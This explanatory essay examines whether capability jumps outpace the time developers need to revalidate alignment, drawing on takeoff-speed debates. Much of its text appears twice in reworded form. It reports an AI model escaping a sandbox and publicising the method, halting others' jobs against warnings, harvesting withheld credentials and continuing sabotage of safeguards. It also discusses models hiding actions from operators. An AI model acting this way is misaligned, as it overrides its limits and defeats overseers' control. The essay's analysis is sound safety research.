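# Measuring capability jumps against the time needed to revalidate alignment

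## Why a stronger model has to be checked again

A capability jump is an unusually large increase in what AI models can do over a given period or number of model releases. People who work on AI safety disagree about how dangerous these jumps are, and some think a jump is dangerous only if it happens faster than developers can check the new model. Developers test a model before they rely on it, but much of what they learn stops applying when they build a stronger one, so they have to test again. If they have enough time, they can find the new model's faults while they can still correct them. Otherwise, they end up relying on a model whose behaviour they know mostly from its weaker predecessor.

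In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". *continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if progress is gradual, there will be a period when AI systems have deceptive tendencies but are bad at deceiving. Researchers can test their ideas on these systems, and can slow down or pause when some critical measurement starts to climb steeply. A true discontinuity would skip that period. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists a related premise among its core assumptions, which is that capability will not leap as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. This assumption is about how capability changes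 with those inputs, not with calendar time.

The word "only" makes this a strong claim, since it implies that even a very large jump is tolerable if there is time to check the model. That is doubtful, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than elsewhere. But the claim also rests on a more basic premise, that a stronger model needs new checks at all. The reason it does has to do with how developers make these models.

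### How a frontier model is made and put to use

A frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a very large set of connected units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by hand. An algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes on its training examples, and the network improves (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

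Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the network learns from a very large amount of data, much of it text from the web. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no consistent way of behaving. Post-training makes it usable. Developers train it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

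During training, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model, called snapshots. Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the snapshot that was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the document reporting the model's capability and safety tests, includes an example. Some of the company's biology tests are slow because experts probe the model by hand or volunteers attempt long tasks with its help. Anthropic ran these on an earlier snapshot and used quick automated tests to argue that the later one had comparable abilities. It was therefore already using evidence from one version to assess another while developing a single model.

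Checks that finish in time for a public release can come too late for a model's first real use, because a company usually puts a finished or nearly finished model to work internally first. This internal deployment may start well before any public release, and it often includes AI research. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the model wrote code and generated data inside the company for six weeks before the public had any documentation of it. The system card came out on 7 April, and even then Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

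Some developers also publish risk reports, which are periodic written arguments about how much catastrophic risk their current models pose. Anthropic's risk report covers all the company's models and its precautions, while a system card covers one new model. If that model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report, Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain publicly how the new model changes the report's analysis.

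### What the checking consists of

Alignment is how reliably a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. It is separate from capability, which is what the model can do. For example, a model may be capable of breaking into a server that blocks its task, but whether it does so depends on its alignment.

Revalidation means gathering new evidence that a changed model is aligned. In the most familiar part, re-testing, the developer runs a fixed set of tests on the new model and compares the scores. If the model fails, the developer retrains it, which produces another version that also needs testing. Re-auditing is an open-ended search for bad behaviour or hidden goals that the fixed tests don't cover. Each part takes a different amount of time, which depends heavily on how sure the developer wants to be.

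Suppose a company has an agent, a model that acts on a computer by itself, and has cleared it for tasks of up to an hour. Testers ran it on several hundred hour-long jobs, read the logs, and found that it sometimes deleted files it should have kept. They trained that habit out and ran the jobs again. Some months later, the company has a successor that can work unattended for three days. The earlier results apply only to the old agent, and no tester has seen what the new one does in hour thirty, when a password has expired, the person who set the task is asleep, and there is a way around the login. The successor passes all the old tests, but they can't show how it behaves that late in a task because every job in them ends within an hour. The company also got from one hour to three days by rewarding the model for finishing long tasks, which may well have taught it to push on where its predecessor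 would have stopped.

The three-day figure is invented, but work of roughly this kind exists. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, putting it into a form a computer can check.

### New abilities, new ways to fail

Something close to the invented case happened with Mythos Preview. During testing, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a restricted computer and get a message to the researcher in charge. It did, and then, unasked, posted details of its method on several public websites. On another occasion, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone's similar jobs despite warnings to be careful. In several cases, it read the memory of running programs to obtain passwords and other credentials that Anthropic had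 deliberately kept from it.

Anthropic did not know the extent of this risk when it first let its staff use the model. Its automated audits, in which one AI model probes another, had difficulty imitating the long sessions on networked computers where the behaviour appeared. A special 24-hour review before internal use also missed the worst of it. The company changed the training several times in response and reports that the final version shows none of the severe misbehaviour, though it still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

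Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, even though it was the best aligned of them by nearly every measure the company has. Anthropic compares it to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs. A stronger model does more damage when it goes wrong. It also tends to solve problems in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, and because it is usually reliable, people give it more access and watch it less. A developer would therefore have to redo the risk assessment even if it knew that its new model was exactly as well aligned as the old one.

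There is also some evidence that particular failures become more likely as models get more capable. *History Anchors* (2026) tested what models do when the log of earlier actions shows an unsafe course of action already under way. Within model families, the stronger models were more easily led to continue it. The paper conjectures that the ability to pick up a pattern from context and extend it, which makes a model good at long tool-using jobs, also makes it good at extending a bad pattern. Anthropic's card contains a similar observation. When outside testers gave Mythos Preview a history in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

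### Tests that have become too easy

Cybench is a public set of hacking challenges that developers have used to measure offensive cyber ability. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts, and the company now considers the test uninformative for frontier models. A perfect score shows that a model is above the test's ceiling but not how far above. Many of Anthropic's objective tests had the same problem, so it fell back on trends in past scores, which it calls noisy, and staff impressions, which it calls subjective.

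Harder tests can be difficult to get. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where hostile governments also bid.

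The loss is worse than it may appear, because companies relied on low scores as a safety argument for years. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cites Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as saying that companies implicitly treated a model's poor results as grounds for calling it safe. That argument was reasonable, since a model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and it required no evidence about alignment. Once a model passes the quiz, the developer needs either effective safeguards or evidence about what the model will do, and that evidence is much harder to get from a scored test.

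### Training that has changed

A stronger model has also been trained differently from its predecessor. Anthropic warns in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so its evidence about that model "does not trivially extend" even to similar later models.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a single step of further training on harmless data undid much of the safe behaviour of a fragile version of Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model. The damage persisted after hundreds more steps. This shows that a good test result before an update cannot guarantee good behaviour after it, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary updates do this kind of harm.

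*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) is a better guide to ordinary practice. It tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four. Some of those changes may be due to chance, but the two largest rises, 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, are hard to explain that way. A newer model is often better behaved, but a buyer who assumes it is will sometimes be badly wrong.

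The growing role of post-training probably makes this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that capability gains now come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size. Developers also use post-training to instil the behaviour they want, so it is hard to raise capability at that stage and be confident that alignment hasn't changed. Models that keep learning while in use would add to the difficulty. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out, such a model drifts away from the version that was tested without anyone releasing an update.

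### How much carries over

Some evidence about alignment carries over from earlier models to a new one. Anthropic makes what it calls a continuity argument, that a new model probably lacks hidden goals because it is trained in broadly the same way as earlier models, which people used very heavily without seeing signs of such goals. The company still used this argument for Mythos Preview but gave it less weight, because the jump in capability from the previous model was larger than the jumps between earlier releases.

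Claude Opus 5, described in Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026), was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, so it could rely on that assessment. By November, it was presenting the alignment risk of Mythos 5.2 as a change from the previous assessment, though the level was still "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with that rating. After a bigger jump in capability, a developer can rely less on its last round of checks and has to establish more from scratch, which I think is the main reason bigger jumps are more dangerous.

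## Why a stronger model has to be checked again

A capability jump is an increase in what AI models can do that is large for the time or number of model releases it takes. People who work on AI safety disagree about how dangerous such jumps are, and one position is that they are dangerous only if developers don't have enough time to check the new model. Developers test a model before they rely on it, but much of what they learn no longer applies when they build a stronger one, so they have to test again. With enough time, they can find the new model's faults while they can still correct them. Otherwise, they end up relying on a model whose behaviour they know mostly from its weaker predecessor.

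Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *continuity assumptions*, explains more of the reasoning. If progress is gradual, AI systems will go through a period when they tend to deceive but do it badly. Researchers can test which of their ideas work on these systems, and slow down or pause when a critical measurement starts to rise steeply. A true discontinuity would skip this period. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), lists a related premise among its core assumptions, namely that capability will not jump as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. This assumption relates capability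 to those inputs rather than to calendar time.

The "only" makes this a strong claim, because it implies that even a very large jump is tolerable if there is time to check. One can doubt that, partly because a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than elsewhere. More basically, the claim assumes that a stronger model needs new checks at all. How developers make these models helps explain why it does.

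### How a frontier model is made and put to use

A frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a very large set of connected units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. Nobody writes its behaviour by hand. Instead, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes on its training examples, and the network improves.

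Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the network learns from a very large amount of data, much of it text from the web. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. In post-training, developers make the model usable by showing it examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

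A developer saves intermediate versions of a model, called snapshots, during development. Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the snapshot that was tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows why this matters. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capability and safety tests. Some of Anthropic's biology tests are slow because experts probe the model by hand or participants attempt long tasks with its help. The company ran these on an earlier snapshot and used quick automated tests to argue that the later one had comparable abilities. Anthropic was therefore already carrying evidence from one version to the next within the development of a single model.

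Companies usually use a finished or nearly finished model internally first, often for AI research itself, and this may start well before any public release. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, and even then gave access only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity. Checks finished in time for a public release can therefore still come too late for the first real use.

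Some developers also publish risk reports, which are periodic arguments about how much catastrophic risk their current models pose. Anthropic's risk report covers all the company's models and its precautions, while a system card covers one new model. If the new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report, the company's policy requires it to publish how the model changes the report's analysis.

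### What the checking consists of

Alignment is the degree to which a model reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. It is separate from capability, which is what the model is able to do. If a model is able to break into a server, its alignment determines whether it does so when the server blocks it from finishing a task.

Revalidation means renewing the evidence that a changed model is aligned. The most familiar part is re-testing, in which the developer runs a fixed set of tests on the new model and compares the scores. If the model fails, the developer retrains it, which produces another version that also needs testing. Re-auditing is an open-ended search for bad behaviour or hidden goals that the fixed tests do not cover. How long revalidation takes depends heavily on how sure the developer wants to be.

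Suppose a company has cleared an agent, meaning a model that acts on a computer by itself, for tasks of up to an hour. Testers ran it on several hundred hour-long jobs, read the logs, and found that it sometimes deleted files it should have left alone. They trained that habit out and ran the jobs again. Some months later the company has a successor that can work unattended for three days. The earlier results are still accurate for the old agent, but no tester has seen what the new one does in hour thirty, when a password has expired, the person who set the task is asleep, and there is a way around the login. The successor passes all the old tests, but every job in them ends within an hour, so they don't cover this situation. The company also got from one hour to three days by rewarding the model for finishing long tasks, which may well have taught it to keep going where the old agent would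 have stopped.

The three days are invented, but roughly similar work exists. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's newest models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means putting it into a form a computer can check.

### New abilities, new ways to fail

Something close to the invented case happened with Mythos Preview. During testing, a simulated user asked an early version to break out of a restricted computer and get a message to the researcher in charge. It did, and then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. On another occasion, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job that anyone was running, despite warnings to be careful. In several cases it read the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic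 had deliberately kept from it.

Anthropic did not know the extent of this risk when it first let its staff use the model. Its automated audits, in which one AI model probes another, were poor at imitating the long sessions on networked computers where the behaviour appeared. A special 24-hour review before internal use also missed the most severe behaviour. The company changed the training several times in response. It reports that it has not seen the final version misbehave as severely, though that version still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake.

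Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, even though it was the best aligned of them by nearly every measure the company has. Anthropic compares it to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs. A stronger model does more damage when it goes wrong. It also tends to solve problems in ways that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, and because it is usually reliable, people give it more access and watch it less. So even if a developer could know that its new model was exactly as well aligned as the old one, it would still have to redo the risk assessment.

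There is also some evidence that particular failures become more likely as models become more capable. *History Anchors* (2026) tested how models act when the log of their earlier actions shows an unsafe course already under way. Within model families, the stronger models were more easily led to continue it. *History Anchors* conjectures that the ability to pick up a pattern from context and extend it, which makes a model good at long tool-using jobs, also makes it good at extending a bad pattern. Anthropic's card contains a similar observation. When outside testers gave Mythos Preview a history in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

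### Tests that have become too easy

Cybench is a public set of hacking challenges that developers have used to measure offensive cyber ability. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each, and the company now considers the test uninformative for frontier models. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test's hardest challenges. Because many of its objective tests had the same problem, Anthropic fell back on trends in past scores, which it calls noisy, and on staff impressions, which it calls subjective.

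Harder tests can be difficult to obtain. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that to do this responsibly the company would have to buy knowledge of such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

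The loss is worse than it may appear, because for some time low scores were the safety argument. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cites Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for the point that companies implicitly treated a model's poor results as grounds for calling it safe. This was reasonable while models scored poorly, since a model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and it required no evidence about alignment. Once a model passes the quiz, the developer needs either safeguards that hold or evidence about what the model will do, and a scored test is a poor source of that evidence.

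### Training that has changed

A stronger model has also been trained differently from its predecessor. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview warns that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so the report's evidence "does not trivially extend" even to similar later models.

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme case. A single training step on harmless data substantially lowered the safety scores of a fragile version of Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, and the scores stayed low after hundreds more steps. This shows that a good test result before an update cannot guarantee good behaviour after it, but it does not show how often ordinary updates do this kind of harm.

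*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) is a better guide to ordinary practice. It tests older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model misbehaved less often in five families and more often in four. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but the two largest increases, 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, are hard to explain that way.

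A shift in the source of capability gains probably adds to the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that these gains now come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size. Developers also use post-training to instil the behaviour they want, so it is hard to raise capability there and be confident that alignment has not changed. Models that keep learning while in use would add to the difficulty. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that such a model drifts away from the tested version even though nobody has released an update.

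### How much carries over

Evidence from earlier models can partly carry over to a new one. Anthropic makes what it calls a continuity argument, that a new model probably lacks hidden goals because it was developed in broadly the same way as earlier models, which people used very heavily without seeing signs of such goals. For Mythos Preview, the company kept this argument but gave it less weight, because the jump in capability from the previous model was larger than those between earlier releases.

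In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic could rely on its earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, because Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. When the jump in capability is larger, a developer can reuse less from its last round of checks and has to find out more from scratch.

A conclusion carried over from an earlier assessment is only as reliable as that assessment, though. Anthropic later raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its August 2026 risk report discusses the reason it gave, which was greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. In November it presented the risk from Mythos 5.2 as a change from the previous assessment and kept the level at "low". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

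### Two speeds, both of which can change

The claim compares how fast capabilities grow with the revalidation time, which is the calendar time needed to revalidate alignment to a stated level of confidence. A developer may allow much less time than that.

The speed of AI progress and the speed of checking can both change. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. AI can also speed up checking. Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarise and screen several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's behaviour in training, which no human team could have read in the time. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expects to go further and have each aligned generation of AI do much of the work of aligning the next. That plan makes every check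 more important, because a misaligned model in that position could sabotage the work in ways that are hard to detect.

Revalidation also takes longer when models take on longer tasks, because a three-day task takes far longer to observe than a one-hour task. If the worst behaviour is rare, testers need a great many runs to see it once. Anthropic concluded from Mythos Preview that keeping its precautions at the same level would not keep risk low, and that it had to improve them faster as capabilities grew. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows for more frequent testing if the rate of progress makes its safety margin inadequate.

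Suppose a proper check of the hypothetical three-day agent takes two months. If the next big improvement is a year away, the company will have ten months of using a model it has checked. If the next improvement is six weeks away, the company will replace the model before the testers finish checking it. The company can avoid this by checking faster or building more slowly.

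## Four ways to say that a capability jump is sudden

An improvement six weeks away comes too soon for the company with the three-day agent because its check takes two months. Most writers on AI progress instead judge suddenness by whether a new model is ahead of the past trend, whether its abilities are out of proportion to the computing power and research behind it, how fast the economy grows, or how long people have to react. These measures often give different results, so two people arguing about whether AI progress is "continuous" may be arguing about different things.

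### Years of past progress

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrives. The researchers pick a metric, such as the longest bridge span in the world, and work out how fast it has been improving. They compare each new record with what the old rate would have produced by that date. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took only five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

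AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It calls a discontinuity robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point departs from it. In the 38 trends it examined, it found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, but only ten events caused one that was both large and robust. Nuclear weapons, for example, delivered about 7,000 years of progress at once in the energy released per weight of explosive. Chess programs showed no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. Neither did AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, though only two earlier years of contest results were available for comparison. AI Impacts mostly chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its counts are at best a loose upper bound on how common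 jumps are.

Grace (2020) explains that the project behind *Discontinuous progress in history* was meant to help people reason about abrupt progress in AI. It is useful for that, but whether a jump counts as a discontinuity depends on which curve one takes to be the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven moderate discontinuities against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

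A change in the rate of progress can also matter more than the jump that starts it. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 broke the airspeed record by a margin equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate, which is only a moderate discontinuity. After that, the record rose by an average of 129 mph a year, up from 16. Anyone who had to test each new record-breaker would probably have cared more about this eightfold increase than about the 1956 jump.

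The ten-year threshold is also very coarse for AI. If a single release brought a year of progress at the previous rate, a developer whose checks take two months would have a serious problem, but AI Impacts would not count the release as even a moderate discontinuity.

### Computing power and research effort

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities should rise fairly smoothly and predictably with their inputs (computing power, research effort and data). If a company increased its computing power tenfold in a month and got the improvement that a tenfold increase usually brings, the assumption would still hold, however little time anyone had to test the result.

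The plan allows for some surprises, but a single jump should not take a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Surprises should also be rare enough that developers can deal with them, and narrow enough that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do. As evidence that broad jumps are unusual, DeepMind cites work that predicted models' average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Another study it cites extrapolated broad test scores across a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by up to 20 points, a wide margin if a safety decision depends on whether the next model can do something.

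Inputs and calendar time come apart most when AI does the research. DeepMind illustrates this with a growth model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that research effort rises in proportion to A. The model then reduces to

dA/dt = k × A^γ, with γ = 1 + λ − β.

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder further progress becomes as A rises. If λ is greater than β, then γ is greater than 1 and every doubling of A takes less time than the one before. When γ is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first took twelve months, the next three would take six months, then three months, then six weeks. This is very sudden in calendar time, but it doesn't violate the continuity assumption, because research effort has been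 growing along with capability.

It isn't clear that λ is greater than β. DeepMind reports an estimate of 0.83 for the ratio of λ to β in computer chess, which is too low for this kind of growth. The median estimate for several other kinds of software is above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out experiments, which may need a lot of computing power and so slow progress.

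If AI also did much of the safety work, as DeepMind plans, capability might look close to its trend when plotted against the amount of thinking done to prepare for it. That would help only if AI sped up checking about as much as it sped up research.

### The doubling of the economy

AI Impacts describes "takeoff" as AI's transition from having a small influence in the world to having an overwhelming one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an economic test of its speed in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

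"Slow" is relative here, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. When Christiano defended the idea in 2021, the world economy was growing at 3 to 4% a year, which would double it in about twenty years.

This test has the advantage of measuring what AI accomplishes rather than its benchmark scores. But *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on the economy until just before transforming it. Output would then rise sharply without the four-year warning.

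One reply to that post calculates the boundary between slow and fast takeoff if AI can fully replace human labour. Suppose AI's output triples every year while human output stays at one unit. In the year that AI's output goes from one unit to three, total output goes from two to four, which is the first doubling within a year. Four years before that year began, AI was producing almost nothing and total output was barely above one, so the economy almost doubled over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow if AI's output at most roughly triples each year, and as fast if it grows more quickly, however smooth the curve is.

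Output is also a late signal of a capability jump. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scenario in which capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories and spread slowly outside them. Outsiders would see little of the change until companies deployed their models, but a developer has to check a model before deploying it.

### Why a smooth curve may not help

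Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, attacked *Takeoff speeds* in a written exchange with its author, Christiano, in September 2021. They disagree about much more than economics, but they start with Christiano's economic test. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay roughly on trend until the world ends, because regulation and slow adoption hold back useful AI products but would not hold back an AI capable of taking over. If so, the economy could never give the warning that Christiano's test relies on.

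The objection applies to other measured trends too. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if the neutron multiplication factor is 0.999 and grows if it is 1.001. A graph of that factor would look unremarkable as it passed 1. Yudkowsky grants that an almost critical reactor existed before the first critical one, but says it existed only an hour earlier.

His example of an AI that conceals its actions is closer to what a safety tester has to worry about. An AI that can hide 95% of its actions has a reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it misbehaving, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. A small, smooth gain in the ability to hide could therefore completely change its behaviour, and until then the operators might take its good behaviour as a sign that their methods work.

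Christiano replies that whatever a world-ending system can do, earlier systems could do nearly as well. If one system could improve itself explosively in a day, some system years earlier could have done it in a month, and the explosion would have started then. When AI's output first becomes comparable to that of humans, he expects AI's impact to take about a year, rather than weeks, to double, with later doublings taking less time. He also thinks people can measure this progress, for instance by tracking how much computing power a fixed task requires. Big leaps happen where few people have been trying, as with Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. They are much less likely in an industry that has already spent trillions on research and found the easy improvements.

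Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about the best precedent. Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains in evolutionary terms, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that a small change in design can hugely increase general ability. Christiano gives the case less weight because evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful at every stage.

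Christiano was not certain of his view and gave a fast takeoff, by his economic definition, a probability of about 30%. Part of his prediction has since come true. AI is speeding up AI research, as Amodei reports, and it began doing so well before anything close to a world-ending catastrophe. This counts against the idea that the first powerful system will appear without warning. It does little to answer the concealment argument, which concerns when a model would start using abilities it already has.

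Yudkowsky and Christiano both accept that weaker systems will come first. Yudkowsky complains that when Christiano says "before", he means "5 years before" and not "5 days before". A weaker system is a useful warning only if people have time to study it and act on what they find.

### Time to respond

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by their length. He measured from when a machine reaches human-level intelligence to when one becomes radically superintelligent. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

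Bostrom chose these bands with human responses in mind. A slow takeoff leaves people time to adapt, while in a fast one they can rely only on preparations already made. He writes of the fast case that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

Bostrom's model of what drives the takeoff covers only the machine. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving the system divided by how hard the system is to improve. Predicting how well people would cope also requires knowing how fast they can act, which may hardly change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares faster technological progress to slowing down everything that does not speed up with it. In its example, the technological change of the past century happens while everyone is awake for only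 an hour and forty minutes a day, so people have about a tenth of the usual time to understand each development and decide what to do.

Bostrom's bands are hard to apply to real models because it isn't obvious when a machine has reached human level, particularly if it is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. The bands also don't account for what people need the time to do. Six months may be plenty for a developer to rerun its tests but far too little for governments to negotiate a treaty.

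Revalidation time is a narrower version of the same idea. It measures how long one response, usually by one developer, takes from when the changed model exists until the evidence reaches the stated level of confidence. A developer can measure this for its current models without first deciding whether they are at human level. It can then compare the result with the time until its next significant improvement, for example as a ratio.

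Revalidation time gains this precision by leaving out a lot, including the time that legislators, competitors and the public need to respond, which may be much longer than a testing team needs. The stated level of confidence also has to stay the same, because a company could otherwise halve its revalidation time just by accepting weaker evidence.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a full check normally takes a developer two months. In the first case, capability follows the smooth curve above, with doublings that take twelve months, six months, three months and six weeks, and each doubling needs a new check. In the second, one training run at a company adds as much capability as twenty years of earlier progress. The company then keeps the model isolated for a year, lets only its testers use it, and builds nothing stronger. In the third, a company updates its model slightly every week and gives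 each update an overnight test but never a full check.

| Measure | Smooth but very fast growth | Huge step, then a year's hold | Small weekly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | Not sudden | Sudden | Not sudden |
| Inputs | Not sudden | Sudden, unless inputs rose as much | Not sudden |
| World output | Sudden, if the gains reach the economy | No signal during the hold | Not sudden, if yearly growth stays modest |
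| Bostrom's takeoff time | Moderate, if it spans his two levels | Fast, if it spans them | Slow or moderate, depending on the total time |
| Revalidation time | Dangerous from the fourth doubling | Enough time, if the check fits into the hold | Dangerous, if the unchecked changes add up |

AI Impacts and Christiano define speed without saying whether it is dangerous, but DeepMind's limits on surprises and any measure of response time imply a judgement about danger.

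In the smooth case, the developer keeps up for three doublings and falls behind on the fourth, which takes six weeks, although nothing unusual happens on the curve at that point. The four doublings took a little under two years. At the first year's rate they would have taken four, so the progress is about two years early, well short of the ten that AI Impacts looks for. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski down safely. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

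The huge step looks worst on most of the other measures, and it also breaks DeepMind's limits if the gains are broad and take the model straight to reliable performance. But the company has a year before anyone relies on the model. The check would take longer than the usual two months because so little of the earlier evidence would carry over, but even if it took eight months, it would finish in time. That doesn't settle whether eight months of testing could expose a model that was hiding its aims, and Yudkowsky would presumably say it couldn't.

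The hold also has to begin before staff put the model to work, and it doesn't stop a competitor from building the same thing. Ending the hold could be abrupt too. Christiano thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research for some reason unrelated to its capabilities, and then one day became willing. A company that gives all its researchers access to a much stronger model at once would be doing something similar on a small scale.

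Small updates are the easiest of the three to overlook. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that people would probably halt a project with an obvious risk of a sudden takeoff. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers are more likely to take each step without evaluating the risk carefully. If the company started a full check of one version, it would release eight more before the check ended.

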